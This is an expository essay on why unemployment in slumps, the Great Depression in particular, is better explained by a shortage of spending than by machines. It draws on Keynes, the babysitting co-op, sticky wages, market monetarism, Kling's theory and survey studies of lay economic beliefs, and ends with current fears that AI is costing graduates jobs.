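Between 1937 and 1938, unemployment rose from 14.3% to about 19%. The Federal Reserve had doubled the reserves banks had to hold, in three steps between July 1936 and May 1937, because it thought their large spare reserves were a danger. The banks wanted those spare reserves, so they cut lending to rebuild them. The Treasury had also stopped new gold from adding to the money supply. A large one-off bonus to war veterans had ended, and workers had begun paying social security taxes. There was no comparable change in technology. Romer rejects the view that stronger unions had made labour too expensive, because higher labour costs should have raised prices, but wholesale prices fell by 9.4%.

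The war is a cruder test, because the government spent so much. Military spending rose from $6.3 billion in 1941 to $63.4 billion in 1943, and by the middle of that year employers were short of workers. This was partly because the armed forces had taken millions of people out of the civilian labour market, a number that peaked at 12.1 million in 1945. But unemployment was only 3.8% in 1948, after most of them had come home. The workers who had supposedly become unnecessary had jobs, even though the factories still had the machines and methods of the 1930s.

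### Did the New Deal keep unemployment high?

Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian are the main dissenters from the spending explanation of the slow recovery. They argue that Roosevelt's New Deal, his programme of reforms, prolonged the Depression by keeping wages and prices too high. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let firms in an industry agree on prices and encouraged workers to organise. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1935, but Cole and Ohanian say its policies effectively continued through a new law protecting unions and weak enforcement of competition law. Real wages rose even though millions of people were looking for work. In their view, high wages discouraged hiring and high prices held down sales.

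This argument seeks to explain why unemployment lasted, but it cannot account for the collapse, which came before the New Deal. Eichengreen and Sachs provide some support for it, finding that industrial production recovered less in European countries where real wages had risen more. In their account, however, real wages were high largely because prices had fallen faster than money wages, and devaluation corrected this by raising prices.

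Field replies that much of the rise in American wages reflected higher productivity, so firms could afford it. He also thinks the main obstacle to recovery was in construction, while Cole and Ohanian emphasise manufacturing. Gauti Eggertsson argued in 2012 that policies to raise prices may even have helped, because interest rates were already near zero and people who expect prices to rise have less reason to postpone spending. Romer's figures also make it hard to call the recovery weak, since output grew by more than 8% a year from 1933 to 1937, though the New Deal could still have slowed it. Neither side of this dispute needs machines to explain the unemployment, and Field relies on technical progress to defend the wage increases.

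### Could innovation have slowed the return to full employment?

Machines may have made recovery harder even if they did not cause the collapse. If output per hour grew steadily at about 2.5% a year, producing the same output would have taken about 18% fewer hours in 1937 than in 1929. This helps explain why unemployment was still 14.3% when production had almost regained its old level. At that rate, output in 1941 had to be about a third higher than in 1929 to provide the same hours of work, and the labour force had also grown.

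In Field's terms, innovation raised potential output (what the economy could produce with everyone employed) faster than actual output was rising. Spending therefore had to rise more before everyone had a job. If innovation had been slower but spending and prices had followed the same path, fewer people would have been unemployed.

But without innovation, spending would probably have been different too. New products and methods give firms a reason to invest, and *Believe it or not!* finds that faster technical change after 1934 contributed to the recovery. Innovation probably both raised the spending needed for full employment and encouraged some of that spending, so its overall effect on unemployment in the 1930s is uncertain. When war orders supplied the rest of the spending, firms hired the unemployed while keeping their new technology.

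## How a shortage of spending puts willing workers out of work

In 1933, about a quarter of American workers had no job, although plenty of people needed shoes, coal and home repairs, and the factories that could have supplied them stood idle. The unemployed couldn't simply work for one another, because firms pay wages in money and need to get that money back from customers. An unemployed baker may want shoes and an unemployed shoemaker may want bread, but neither has money to spend, so neither the bakery nor the shoe factory has a reason to hire. If enough people like them had jobs, their spending would give firms a reason to employ them.

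### From saving to layoffs

A shortage of spending can start when people decide to save more. In his *General Theory* (1936), Keynes described an act of saving as "a decision not to have dinner to-day". A couple who stay at home cancel one restaurant meal without ordering another for next month. The restaurant loses a sale today and has no reason to expect a bigger one later, so it has no reason to keep its staff busy preparing for one.

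Suppose many households cut their spending at once, perhaps because they fear for their jobs. Restaurants and shops sell less, order less from their suppliers and lay off some of their workers. Those workers then have less to spend, so other firms lose sales and lay off workers too. People who still have jobs see the layoffs and become more cautious.

In a hypothetical economy with 1,000 units of money, each unit changes hands ten times a year, so total spending is 10,000. All of it goes to workers, who each earn 100 a year, so 100 people have jobs. People then decide to keep more cash relative to what they spend, so each unit changes hands only nine times a year. Spending falls to 9,000, which pays for 90 workers at the same wage.

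The ten who lose their jobs are as skilled as before, and no machine has replaced them. People as a group have not managed to build up their cash, because there are still only 1,000 units of money and one person can hold more only if someone else holds less. Instead, incomes have fallen until people want to hold no more than 1,000 units in total.

Machines do not affect this calculation directly. If a new machine doubled output per worker, firms could sell twice as many goods at half the price, and spending of 10,000 would still pay 100 workers. This assumes that all the spending still goes to workers and none to the machine's owner.

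If people give up restaurant dinners to buy bicycles, bicycle makers hire more workers, but if they do so to hold money, no private firm can hire anyone to make more of it. Unemployment then develops, Keynes wrote, "because people want the moon". A central bank can make more money. If it raised the amount in the invented economy from 1,000 to 1,111, spending would return to about 10,000 even if each unit changed hands only nine times.

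### The multiplier

Mill had seen a century earlier that people could all prefer money to goods, but he thought this could only be temporary. Keynes explained why it could last, using the multiplier, an idea his colleague Richard Kahn had introduced in 1931.

Suppose that people spend 60% of each extra unit of income and save the rest, and cut their spending by 60% of any income they lose. Firms then cancel 50 units' worth of new machinery. The people who would have built it lose 50 of income and spend 30 less. The people who would have sold them things lose 30 and spend 18 less, and so on. The total fall in income is:

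*50 + 30 + 18 + 10.8 + … = 50 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 125*

A shorter way to get the same answer is to split the fall in income into the fall in investment and the fall in consumption. Consumption makes up 60% of the fall in income, so the fall of 50 in investment is the other 40%, and the total is 50 ÷ 0.4 = 125. In general, if people spend a share *c* of each extra unit of income, the multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − *c*), which is 2.5 here.

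Income stops falling because people save less as they get poorer. Once income has fallen by 125, saving has fallen by 40% of that, or 50, and again matches investment. Nothing in the calculation then raises income again. Keynes could therefore argue that an economy might settle at high unemployment instead of returning to normal on its own.

In the economy with 100 workers, a cut of 400 in investment would lower spending by 1,000. Four people who make machinery would lose their jobs, and so would six who make things that people can no longer afford. A slump that starts in one industry therefore spreads to others, including those where technology has not changed.

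The size of the multiplier is much less certain than its direction. Keynes used early American statistics to estimate it at about 2.5, which implied that people spent no more than 60% to 70% of extra income. He called the figures "very precarious" and thought this share was improbably low for a slump. He also expected the multiplier to be smaller in a country that imported a lot, since some of the extra spending would create jobs abroad. Romer's estimate of the effect of budget policy between the wars is about a tenth of what a multiplier of 2.5 would suggest.

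The multiplier also works in reverse, so government projects can create more jobs than they fill directly. Keynes expected this effect to be strongest in a deep slump. In one of his invented examples, the economy has 10 million workers. Hiring 100,000 people for public works raises total employment by 1.2 million when only 5.2 million people have jobs, but by just 200,000 when 9 million have jobs. He suggested that the Treasury could bury bottles full of banknotes in old coal mines and let private firms dig them up. He added that building houses would be more sensible, but that digging for banknotes would be better than nothing.

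### The babysitting co-op

The best-known example of a spending shortage comes from a babysitting co-operative in Washington, D.C., which had no firms or wages. In the early 1970s, its members, well over a hundred couples, looked after each other's children and paid each other in scrip, pieces of paper that were each worth half an hour of babysitting. *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis* (1977), by Joan and Richard Sweeney, who had been members, described what went wrong.

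New members received 20 hours' worth of scrip and had to return the same amount when they left. Each couple also paid the co-op 14 hours' worth a year to cover its running costs. The co-op paid some of this scrip to its officers, who could spend it, but kept the rest, which left less for members to use.

Couples wanted a reserve of scrip in case they needed to go out several times in a row. When scrip was scarce, many tried to build up their reserves by babysitting more and going out less. But a couple could babysit only when another couple went out. As couples went out less, scrip became harder to earn, and they became even less willing to spend what they had. Couples who would have liked to go out stayed home, while others who would gladly have babysat for them had no one to babysit for.

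The co-op first tried to solve this with a rule requiring couples to go out more often, which did not work. Krugman, who made the story famous, wrote in Slate in 1998 that many of the members were lawyers and were hard to convince that the problem was monetary. Eventually the co-op began giving new members 30 hours' worth of scrip while still asking for only 20 back when they left. Couples went out more, which gave others more chances to babysit, and the slump ended.

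The extra scrip kept accumulating, and within a few years the co-op had the opposite problem. Everyone wanted to go out and hardly anyone wanted to babysit. The Sweeneys blamed too much scrip and a fixed price on their opening page, which kitchen table math's *boom and bust* (2011) reproduces. Most members instead thought that others were not doing their part. The writer Matthew Klein later pointed out that the co-op had also caused the original shortage, by collecting more scrip than it spent. Marginal Revolution's *The baby sitting co-op story, examined in light of the original source* (2011) says his account shows how much the popular version leaves out, but agrees that money still mattered.

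The story is good evidence that a slump can happen without anyone becoming less able or less willing to work. The members were as good at babysitting as before, and they started going out again when they had more scrip. In *The Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op*, Hens, Schenk-Hoppé and Vogt (2007) proved that a market of this kind, with fixed prices, has a best quantity of money.

A national economy differs from the co-op in several ways. The co-op's rules fixed the price of babysitting. If couples could have bargained, a piece of scrip might have bought a whole hour, and the same amount of scrip would have paid for twice as much babysitting. The economist Asad Zaman notes that the co-op had only one good and used money only to trade babysitting at one time for babysitting at another. It had no employers, banks or investment, and couples who couldn't find babysitting work missed some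 evenings out but didn't lose their livelihood.

The most important difference between the co-op and a national economy is that every member could do the only job there was. Nobody could have the wrong skills or live in the wrong region, so structural unemployment was impossible. The co-op therefore shows how a shortage of spending causes unemployment, but we cannot use it to estimate how much of a country's unemployment has this cause.

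### Why wages do not fall quickly

In principle, firms in the invented economy could employ all 100 people again if wages fell from 100 to 90 and spending stayed at 9,000. Prices would also fall by about 10%, so workers could buy as much as before.

Many economists before Keynes held similar views. Grieve describes how A. C. Pigou, a leading Cambridge economist, argued in 1933 that British real wages had settled too high after the First World War. On this view, workers were pricing themselves out of jobs, and their unemployment was in effect voluntary.

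Keynes did not find it plausible that workers' wage demands caused unemployment in the United States in 1932. Employment varied widely without any obvious change in the wages workers demanded or how much they could produce, and he saw no sign that workers were more stubborn in a slump than in a boom. He proposed a test for involuntary unemployment. If prices rose slightly while money wages stayed the same, real wages would fall. If employers would then hire more people, and enough people would still want the jobs, the additional people hired were involuntarily unemployed before prices rose.

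The test depends on workers responding differently to a pay cut than to a rise in prices, though both lower real wages. Money wages are sticky, meaning they fall slowly or not at all when spending falls, but workers seldom strike just because prices have gone up. Keynes thought this was reasonable. A pay cut at one firm leaves its workers worse off compared with everyone else, and they cannot be sure that others will accept the same cut, whereas a rise in prices affects all workers at once.

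Milton Friedman compared changing a currency's value to daylight saving time. Changing the value of a currency is easier than renegotiating every wage, just as changing the clocks is easier than persuading everyone to start work an hour earlier.

Wages are sticky for reasons besides strong unions. TheMoneyIllusion's *Why is aggregate demand so confusing?* cites evidence from rural India, where one might expect wages to be flexible. The economist Supreet Kaur found that money wages there rose after good rainfall but did not usually fall in droughts. Wages were more likely to fall in a drought when inflation was higher. This fits Keynes's argument, because inflation lowers real wages without anyone having to accept a cut in money wages.

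### Why general wage cuts may not help

Keynes argued that wage cuts might not restore employment even if workers accepted them, so his case did not rest mainly on sticky wages. A single firm that cuts wages can lower its prices and sell more, because few of its customers are its own workers. But if every firm cuts wages, their customers' incomes fall too.

| Case | Total spending | Wage | People employed |
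|---|---|---|---|
| Full employment | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Spending falls, wages do not | 9,000 | 100 | 90 |
| Wages also fall, and spending stays at 9,000 | 9,000 | 90 | 100 |
| Wages also fall, and spending falls by another 10% | 8,100 | 90 | 90 |

Pigou's remedy assumes the outcome in the third row of the table. In the fourth row, workers have taken a pay cut and ten people are still unemployed. Keynes said nobody would deny that lower wages create jobs if total spending stays the same, but he questioned whether it would stay the same when wages fell.

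He did not claim that spending always falls as far as it does in the fourth row. Lower wages can help a country export more, and they can encourage investment if firms believe wages have reached their lowest point and will soon rise. When wages and prices fall, people also need less cash for everyday purchases, which leaves more to lend and lowers interest rates. A large enough fall in wages could in theory lower interest rates enough to restore full employment.

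But a central bank can achieve the same thing by creating money, without years of disputes over pay, and Keynes thought that only a "foolish person" would choose wage cuts instead. He was especially worried about wages that fell slowly. If firms expect wages to be 2% lower next year, they have a reason to postpone investment, and he estimated that this has roughly the same effect as raising interest rates by two percentage points. He therefore preferred to keep the general level of money wages stable.

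### Debts and interest rates

Falling wages and prices also make debts harder to repay. A household that earns 100 and owes 30 a year has 70 left to spend. After a 10% pay cut, it has 60. Even if prices also fall by 10%, that 60 buys only what 67 did before. Lenders gain what borrowers lose, but they are often richer and may spend less of it. Firms with large debts may go bankrupt. Joan Robinson, in *Introduction to the Theory of Employment*, considered this central to Keynes's theory of prices. In her summary, a general wage cut would lower prices, add to the burden of debt and discourage investment.

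When people save more, banks have more to lend, so borrowing should become cheaper and firms should invest more. If interest rates fell far enough, investment would replace the lost consumption and nobody would need to lose a job. But cash always pays 0%, so few people will lend at rates much lower than that. Keynes thought that long-term rates might not fall below 2% or 2.5%, because arranging loans is costly and lenders worry that rates will rise later. Several central banks have since set short-term rates below zero, but only slightly.

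Krugman extended the babysitting story to explain this. Suppose the co-op lends scrip and charges interest. In winter, few couples want to go out, but many want to earn scrip for the summer. The co-op can encourage outings by charging less interest. But if people dislike winter outings enough, there will be too few even when borrowing is free. Economists call this a liquidity trap. Krugman thought Japan was in one in 1998.

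### Keynesians and market monetarists

Economists who accept the spending explanation disagree about who should fix the shortage. Keynesians usually add up spending by type: consumption, investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports. They ask which type has fallen, and they want the central bank to cut interest rates in response. If rates are already near zero, they want the government to spend more or tax less.

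Market monetarists, of whom the American economist Scott Sumner is the best known, begin with nominal GDP, which equals the quantity of money multiplied by how often it changes hands in a year. Employers and workers agree on wages expecting nominal GDP to keep growing at about its usual rate. If it grows much more slowly or falls, firms take in less money than they expected but still have the same wages to pay, so they cut jobs.

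In *Aggregate demand*, a 2013 post on TheMoneyIllusion, Sumner responded to the suggestion that demand was weak because companies had not invented enough attractive products. He asked readers to imagine that every shop in America sold everything for one cent next Tuesday, including diamonds and Ferraris. If nobody bought more than usual, a lack of attractive products would be the problem. But people would rush to buy, so they lack money to spend rather than things they want.

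Sumner's remedy is for the central bank to target nominal GDP. It would promise to keep total spending on a steadily rising path, creating more money when people spend it more slowly and less when they spend it faster. This policy differs from inflation targeting when something other than spending pushes prices up. If oil becomes scarce, for example, inflation rises and output falls, and a central bank that considers only inflation may reduce total spending just as the economy is weakening. Sumner suspected that the Federal Reserve had made this mistake in 2008 and 2011.

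A successful target would make the multiplier largely irrelevant. If firms cancelled 50 units' worth of machinery, the central bank would raise other spending by 50, preventing the later rounds of losses. The central bank would also offset the effect of public works on total spending. Keynes's multiplier therefore applies best when the central bank cannot or will not respond. Such offsetting may partly explain Romer's low estimate of the effect of budget policy, though she based it on only two recessions.

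The main disagreement is about what central banks can do when interest rates are near zero. In a 2014 post for Econlib, Sumner presented the debate as an exchange between two sides. One side says that a central bank cannot make up for people spending money more slowly. The other says that it can keep creating money to buy bonds and other assets, and that no central bank has come close to running out of things to buy. Sumner takes the second view, but he ends the exchange with his opponents' reply that central banks are reluctant to buy on the scale required.

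The American recovery after 1933 supports Sumner's view of what money growth can do, because money growth seems to have driven the recovery even though interest rates were already very low. But most of that money came from gold inflows, so the episode is weaker evidence about what central banks will choose to do.

### Kling's objection

Arnold Kling, an American economist who once worked at the Federal Reserve, rejects both versions. In *PSST*, Kling (2011) offers an alternative he calls "patterns of sustainable specialization and trade". People have jobs because they fit into complicated arrangements in which each firm makes something that others will pay for. New technology, foreign competition or a change in tastes can make some of these arrangements unprofitable. Workers then remain unemployed while entrepreneurs search for new arrangements by trial and error.

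In a 2011 post for Econlib, Kling accepted that a nurse could find work more easily than a construction worker, but said that skills were only part of the explanation. In his view, a capable accountant or lorry driver can be out of work because nobody has yet worked out which business would make good use of them. In his 2016 book, quoted in New World Economics' *Specialization and Trade*, he says that neither "tinkering" by the Federal Reserve nor government deficits will create these new patterns.

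He also attacks the reliance on sticky wages, asking why workers who refuse a pay cut when prices are steady would accept the same loss of purchasing power when prices rise. Keynes answered that a cut in money wages changes a worker's pay relative to other people's. That is reasonable, but it does not explain how long wages should stay sticky. A long slump is therefore harder to attribute to sticky wages than a short one.

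Kling thinks that major recessions happen when too many arrangements become unsustainable at once. A reader asked him what causes these clusters, which his theory has difficulty explaining. A fall in spending would cause them. When spending drops by 10%, a firm that was profitable a year earlier can lose money even though its product is as useful as ever. Nobody needs to find new work for its employees, because their old work will be profitable again when customers have money to spend. The co-op recovered this way, with the same couples doing the same babysitting.

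Prices offer another way to compare the theories. If firms produce less because old arrangements have failed, but people spend as much as before, prices should rise because the same money is buying fewer goods. If spending has fallen, prices should fall or rise more slowly. Kling's theory does not explain the steep fall in American prices after 1929 unless something also reduced spending.

The two ideas can still work together, particularly in a slow recovery. A reader quoted in Econlib's *my psst papers* (2012) compares the economy to a Rubik's Cube and money to the oil that lets it turn. Oil does not solve the cube, but without enough of it every move is slow. If some jobs have gone for good, perhaps because of new machines, entrepreneurs have to find new work for those people, and they are more likely to take that risk when customers are spending.

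## Why machines are easier to blame than missing spending

Since the 1930s, economists have had a workable explanation of how a shortage of spending causes unemployment, but it has never become common sense. The idea that machines take jobs hardly needs explaining. Part of the reason is probably that machines are easier to notice and reason about than missing spending. Surveys support some of this account, and the rest is informed guesswork.

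### Visible machines and invisible sales

When a supermarket installs self-service checkouts, customers can see machines where the cashiers used to sit. The manager can say how many cashiers the shop no longer needs, and the cashiers know what replaced them.

Suppose each of the 4,000 households in a small town eats out one less time a month and saves $25. Local restaurants lose $100,000 a month, enough to pay 40 people $2,500 each. Each household's change is unremarkable, and a waiter who loses a job cannot identify the customers who stayed home. The restaurant's owner knows that trade is slow, but cannot easily tell whether the whole country is spending less or diners prefer the restaurant across the street.

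The jobs that machines create indirectly are also hard to see. If the checkouts make groceries cheaper and shoppers spend the savings on haircuts, the new hairdresser has no reason to connect the job with the supermarket. The nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat urged readers to look for such hidden effects, which an article from the Mercatus Center, an American research centre, calls "seeing the unseen". The American economist Bryan Caplan, who has written extensively about how the public's economic beliefs differ from economists', recalls in *Straight Talk About Economic Literacy* that he took technological unemployment seriously until he read Bastiat.

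Looking for unseen effects does not always lead to the spending explanation, though. In Bastiat's best-known example, a boy breaks a window and the glazier gains work, but the window's owner can no longer afford new shoes, so the shoemaker loses a sale. Bastiat concludes that spending in one place replaces spending in another. That is right if the owner would have bought the shoes, but in a slump the owner might have kept the money.

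### From one firm to the whole economy

People learn about the economy mainly from their own workplace and household, but what is true there may not be true of the economy as a whole. Suppose there are 100 firms, each paying 100 in wages, and workers spend all their pay evenly across the firms. One firm lays off workers and cuts its wage bill by 10. It loses only 0.1 in sales, because those workers did nearly all their shopping elsewhere, so its manager sees profits rise by 9.9. If all 100 firms do the same, each saves 10 in wages but loses 10 in sales, and profits don't change.

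The same goes for saving, since one family can build up its savings by spending less but all families together cannot. Krugman's imaginary journalist made this kind of mistake about machines by judging the whole economy from its automated factories.

*Economic complexities and cognitive hurdles* (2018), a commentary in a psychology journal, argues that limits on memory make it hard for laypeople to grasp aggregation, indirect causes and equilibrium. *Thinking about the Economy, Deep or Shallow?* (Mei and Wu, 2025) uses a survey to estimate that people follow a chain of economic causes for about 2.6 steps.

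The machine explanation needs only one step, from the checkout to the cashier's lost job. The spending explanation takes two steps from households' saving to the waiters' lost jobs, and two more to the lost jobs of the shop assistants who used to serve the waiters. The usual reply to the machine explanation is also long. Cheaper groceries leave shoppers with money left over, they spend it on other things, and that spending creates new jobs. Someone who stops after two or three steps will see the cashier's lost job but miss the new ones. Applying Mei and Wu's model to these explanations is an inference, because the model is about inflation and interest rates.

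### Money and wants

The writer Alan Watts compared the Great Depression to a builder who turns up for work and is told he can't build that day because there are no inches. The materials and the workers are there, and a unit of measurement cannot run out. Economists have often described money in much the same way. *Taking Money Seriously* quotes the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1752 that money is "nothing but the representation of labour and commodities".

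People use inches only to measure, but they use money for more than comparing prices. A carpenter may save it for a bad year, or need to collect it from a customer before paying an assistant. Hume knew this, because in the same essay he described how new money encourages work and trade before prices have adjusted. The members of the babysitting co-op had trouble seeing it, and tried to fix a shortage of scrip with a rule requiring members to go out.

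The word "demand" is also confusing, because in ordinary English it means wanting something insistently, and people in a slump obviously still want things. A family with worn-out shoes would find it absurd to hear that the shoe factory had closed for lack of demand. Even Yudkowsky, who favours the spending explanation, avoids the phrase "aggregate demand shock" in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* as too fancy, and writes about problems in the financial system instead.

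Economists do not agree on what aggregate demand means either. In *AD bleg* (2014), Sumner wrote that he had used the phrase about a thousand times on his blog, and asked readers what other economists meant by it. Chris House, another macroeconomist, had just admitted that he had no particularly clear definition. Some economists, including Sumner, mean total spending in money. Others mean the quantity of goods and services that people buy, and in textbooks the phrase often refers to a curve relating that quantity to the price level.

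Whether the spending explanation can be tested depends on how we define aggregate demand. Sumner argues on TheMoneyIllusion that if it means the quantity of goods people buy, it must fall in every recession, because output falls and every sale is also a purchase. The claim that weak demand caused a recession would then be true by definition. If aggregate demand means nominal GDP, the claim can be wrong. Sumner's example is Zimbabwe, where real output fell by more than a tenth while nominal GDP rose enormously, so too little spending can't explain the collapse.

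People who find the term "aggregate demand" slippery therefore have a point. But at least one reader, a self-described layperson named Kenneth Duda, understood the basic idea. He described aggregate demand as how much people are willing and able to spend, and said that a recession caused by weak demand would end if people spent more.

### A cure that looks like the disease

The remedy for a shortage of spending is more spending, often by a government that is already in debt. This can sound irresponsible, because slumps frequently follow years of heavy borrowing. A family that has overspent needs to cut back, and it seems natural to expect the same of a country. The usual remedies for technological unemployment, such as retraining, do not sound irresponsible.

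Moral judgements may influence beliefs about causes more generally. Sumner reports in a 2009 post, *Why is economics so counterintuitive?*, that students nearly always expect a firm to pass higher costs on to customers, but are much less likely to expect it to pass on lower costs. He suspects they reason that companies are greedy and that cutting prices would be generous. But a greedy firm that gains by raising its price when costs go up should also gain by lowering it when costs come back down.

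Sumner compares this to an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. Participants read about a chief executive who approves a profitable project and says the environment does not matter. In one version the project harms the environment, and most participants said the harm was intentional. In the other it helps the environment, and most said the help was unintentional.

This is only indirect evidence about slumps. Sumner's post does not discuss aggregate demand, and he wrote that his list of reasons was "just off the top of my head". He also accepted in reply to a reader that participants might use the word "intentionally" differently for good and bad results. Still, someone who sees a slump as punishment for past extravagance will probably be slow to accept that people are now spending too little.

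Another reader thought the problem was just a lack of education, since nobody finds it obvious that the planets revolve around the sun until someone teaches them. Sumner answered that even his advanced students made basic mistakes about supply and demand.

### What Americans and economists said in 1996

In the summer of 1996, interviewers telephoned 1,510 randomly chosen Americans and 250 economists with doctorates for the *Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy* (1996), a joint project of The Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University. They read out 18 possible reasons why the economy was not doing better, and asked whether each was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason at all. The table lists six of the reasons and how many people called each one major.

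| Possible reason | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is displacing workers | 46% | 2% |
| Companies are sending jobs overseas | 68% | 6% |
| Companies are downsizing | 59% | 5% |
| Business productivity is growing too slowly | 34% | 53% |
| The federal deficit is too big | 77% | 32% |
| People are not saving enough | 51% | 56% |

The two groups disagreed sharply about machines. Almost three-quarters of the economists said that technology displacing workers was not a reason at all, compared with 15% of the public. More than half of the economists had nearly the opposite worry, that output per worker was rising too slowly.

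But when interviewers asked the public to choose the most important of all 18 reasons, only 2% chose technology, compared with 13% who chose jobs going overseas and 14% who chose the deficit. In a separate question, 70% said that more technology in the workplace was good for the economy. At least 16% must therefore have believed both that technology was good for the economy and that technology displacing workers was a major problem. These beliefs are compatible, because a machine can make a country richer and still put someone out of work.

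We also can't learn from the survey whether people prefer machines to weak spending as an explanation, because weak spending wasn't on the list. The question also wasn't specifically about unemployment, which was about 5.5% at the time. Many respondents thought it was far higher. Their average guess was 20.6%, and only 11% guessed between 5% and 6%. *Bridging the Gap between the Public's and Economists' Views of the Economy* (Blendon, 1997) also reports that people's perceptions of their own experience led them to a different picture of the economy from the official statistics.

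Economists were slightly more likely than the public to say that people saved too little, but they were answering in 1996, when the economy was not in a slump. When almost everyone has a job, extra saving can pay for investment without putting anyone out of work. Because saving can help the economy in one year and harm it in another, its effects are hard to learn from experience.

Caplan (2001), in *What Makes People Think like Economists?*, tested whether economists' views differed from the public's only because economists were richer, better educated or more secure in their jobs. After he adjusted for these and other differences, economists and the public still disagreed on 31 of 37 questions. Members of the public tended to agree more with economists if they were well educated, were male, were confident of keeping their jobs, or had seen their incomes rise or expected them to. A high income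 by itself made little difference, and conservative views did not bring people closer to economists overall.

Caplan attributes much of the disagreement about jobs to "make-work bias", a tendency to treat any loss of jobs as bad for the economy. He considers the fear of machines its most basic form. He argues for trusting economists over the public, just as he would trust mathematicians about mathematics. This is a fair presumption, but mathematicians can usually prove that they are right, and economists have changed their minds about machines before, as Ricardo did. The finding about job security may also partly reflect workers who expect to lose their jobs because they have seen their employer buying machines, not because they misunderstand economics.

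### How people predict the effects of the same event

A more recent study comes closer to testing whether people find the spending explanation difficult. In *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy* (2021), Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues gave about 2,200 American households and 1,100 economic experts the same information about unemployment and inflation. Each person considered two of four possible events and predicted unemployment a year later with and without each event. The difference between the two predictions measures how much the person thought the event would change unemployment.

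| Event | Usual textbook effect on unemployment | Experts who predicted it | Households who predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government spends more on defence | Falls | 80% | 43% |
| The Federal Reserve raises interest rates | Rises | 72% | 51% |
| Income tax goes up | Rises | 69% | 55% |
| Oil becomes more expensive | Rises | 65% | 62% |

Households and experts nearly agreed about higher oil prices, which affect jobs largely by raising firms' costs. They disagreed more about the other three events, which textbooks treat mainly as changes in spending. They disagreed most about higher government spending, which 39% of households expected to raise unemployment. On average, experts expected it to lower unemployment by 0.31 percentage points, while households expected almost no change.

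In a follow-up survey, Andre and colleagues asked 2,126 households and 375 experts what they had in mind when they made their predictions. For government spending, 53% to 63% of experts picked each explanation in which people or firms bought more, compared with 25% to 33% of households. Households were twice as likely as experts to think that people would cut back because they expected higher taxes later. These differences in thinking could statistically account for the whole gap between households' and experts' predictions about unemployment.

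People who had worked for a supplier of the armed forces were more likely to think of higher demand for products and workers, and they predicted a larger fall in unemployment. This is probably because they had seen what happens to a firm when government orders arrive.

To test whether such thoughts change predictions, Andre and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,521 people. Some of them had to say whether firms would face higher or lower demand before predicting how higher interest rates would affect inflation. The question made them more likely to mention demand when explaining their reasoning, and it lowered their predictions of inflation. Many people can therefore reason about demand when a question draws their attention to it. The experiment did not cover predictions of unemployment, but it suggests that people have difficulty partly because spending does not come to mind.

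The study supports only the claim that people find the effects of spending hard to understand. None of its four events was the introduction of a new machine, so it cannot show that people find the machine explanation easier.

An earlier study may help explain the pattern. In *Lay understanding of macroeconomic causation*, Leiser and Aroch (2009) asked people with and without training in economics how a rise in each of 19 economic indicators would affect each of the others. People without training answered most of the questions, even though they rated their own understanding as medium to low. They seemed to use what Leiser and Aroch call the "good-begets-good heuristic", assuming that good things lead to other good things and bad things to other bad things.

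This rule gives the textbook answer when taxes or interest rates go up, if people regard those as bad. So some households in Andre and colleagues' study may have made the textbook prediction without thinking about spending. The rule gives no clear answer about government spending, which some people like and others do not. It also makes it hard to believe that thrift can cause unemployment or that a budget deficit can reduce it.

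But the good-begets-good heuristic should also make people doubt the machine explanation. Most Americans in 1996 thought technology was good for the economy, so they should have expected it to create jobs. The heuristic may therefore explain why people resist the spending explanation, but not why they blame machines. The visibility of machines is a more promising explanation for that, although none of these studies tested it directly.

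### Why stories about machines return in slumps

The economist Robert Shiller offers another reason in *Narrative Economics* (2019). He argues that economic stories spread like diseases. People catch a story, pass it on for a while, and then lose interest. The story keeps spreading as long as each person passes it on to more than one new person before losing interest.

A small change in how often people repeat a story can therefore have a large effect on how far it spreads. Suppose 100 people are telling a story and each passes it on to 0.9 others on average. After ten rounds, about 35 people are telling it. If each passes it on to 1.1 others instead, the number is about 259 and still growing.

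Shiller thinks stories about labour-saving machines never quite disappear. Few people repeat them in good times, but they spread in a slump, when many people fear for their jobs and want to know why others have lost theirs. New inventions also let people tell the old story with new details. The word "robot", for example, comes from a Czech play of 1920 and became popular in English shortly before the Depression. Missing spending offers no similar character or object for a story.

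He also suggests that the story can do harm even if it is wrong. People who expect a machine to take their job may put off buying a car or a house. If enough of them do this, firms lose sales and lay off workers. People might then take the layoffs as proof that machines were to blame.

Shiller's evidence consists largely of old newspapers, books and counts of how often certain phrases appeared. These record when people talked about machines, but it is hard to tell from them whether the talk changed what people bought. A slump would increase worry and reduce spending even if the worry itself had no effect on spending. Caplan's results offer some independent support for the idea that hard times make economists' views less popular. He found that people with more job security and rising incomes agree more with economists. If the same pattern holds over time, he reasoned, the public should agree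 more with economists when the economy is growing quickly, but he left this for others to test.

People now tell the same story about AI, although the United States is not in a slump. Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, reported for NPR that many recent graduates blamed AI for their difficulty in finding a job, while economists were less sure. New graduates had a higher unemployment rate than workers in general. A graduate who gets no reply to an application cannot tell whether the employer is using AI instead, has too few customers or has hired someone else, but AI is an obvious thing to blame because it is constantly in the news.

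The disagreement is probably about more than whether AI will improve, because the effect on jobs also depends on what firms and customers do. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public, carried out between October 2025 and February 2026. All four groups expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, 2026), which reports the survey, describes the evidence so far on AI's economic effects as mixed.

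### When the intuition is right

We can't judge whether an explanation is true from why people find it attractive. Economists' beliefs have psychological causes too. In Andre and colleagues' follow-up survey, 22% of experts explicitly referred to an economic model when they explained their predictions, and no households did. An economist who has spent years studying models of demand may think of weak spending first, even when unemployment has another cause.

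People who blame a machine for the loss of a particular job are often right. Telephone operators knew that dial telephones had replaced them, and statistics about national spending would not have explained their job losses better. They would have been wrong only if they had concluded that dial telephones explained the national unemployment rate. The lump-of-labour fallacy makes that conclusion tempting, but someone could also reach it from evidence about the whole economy.

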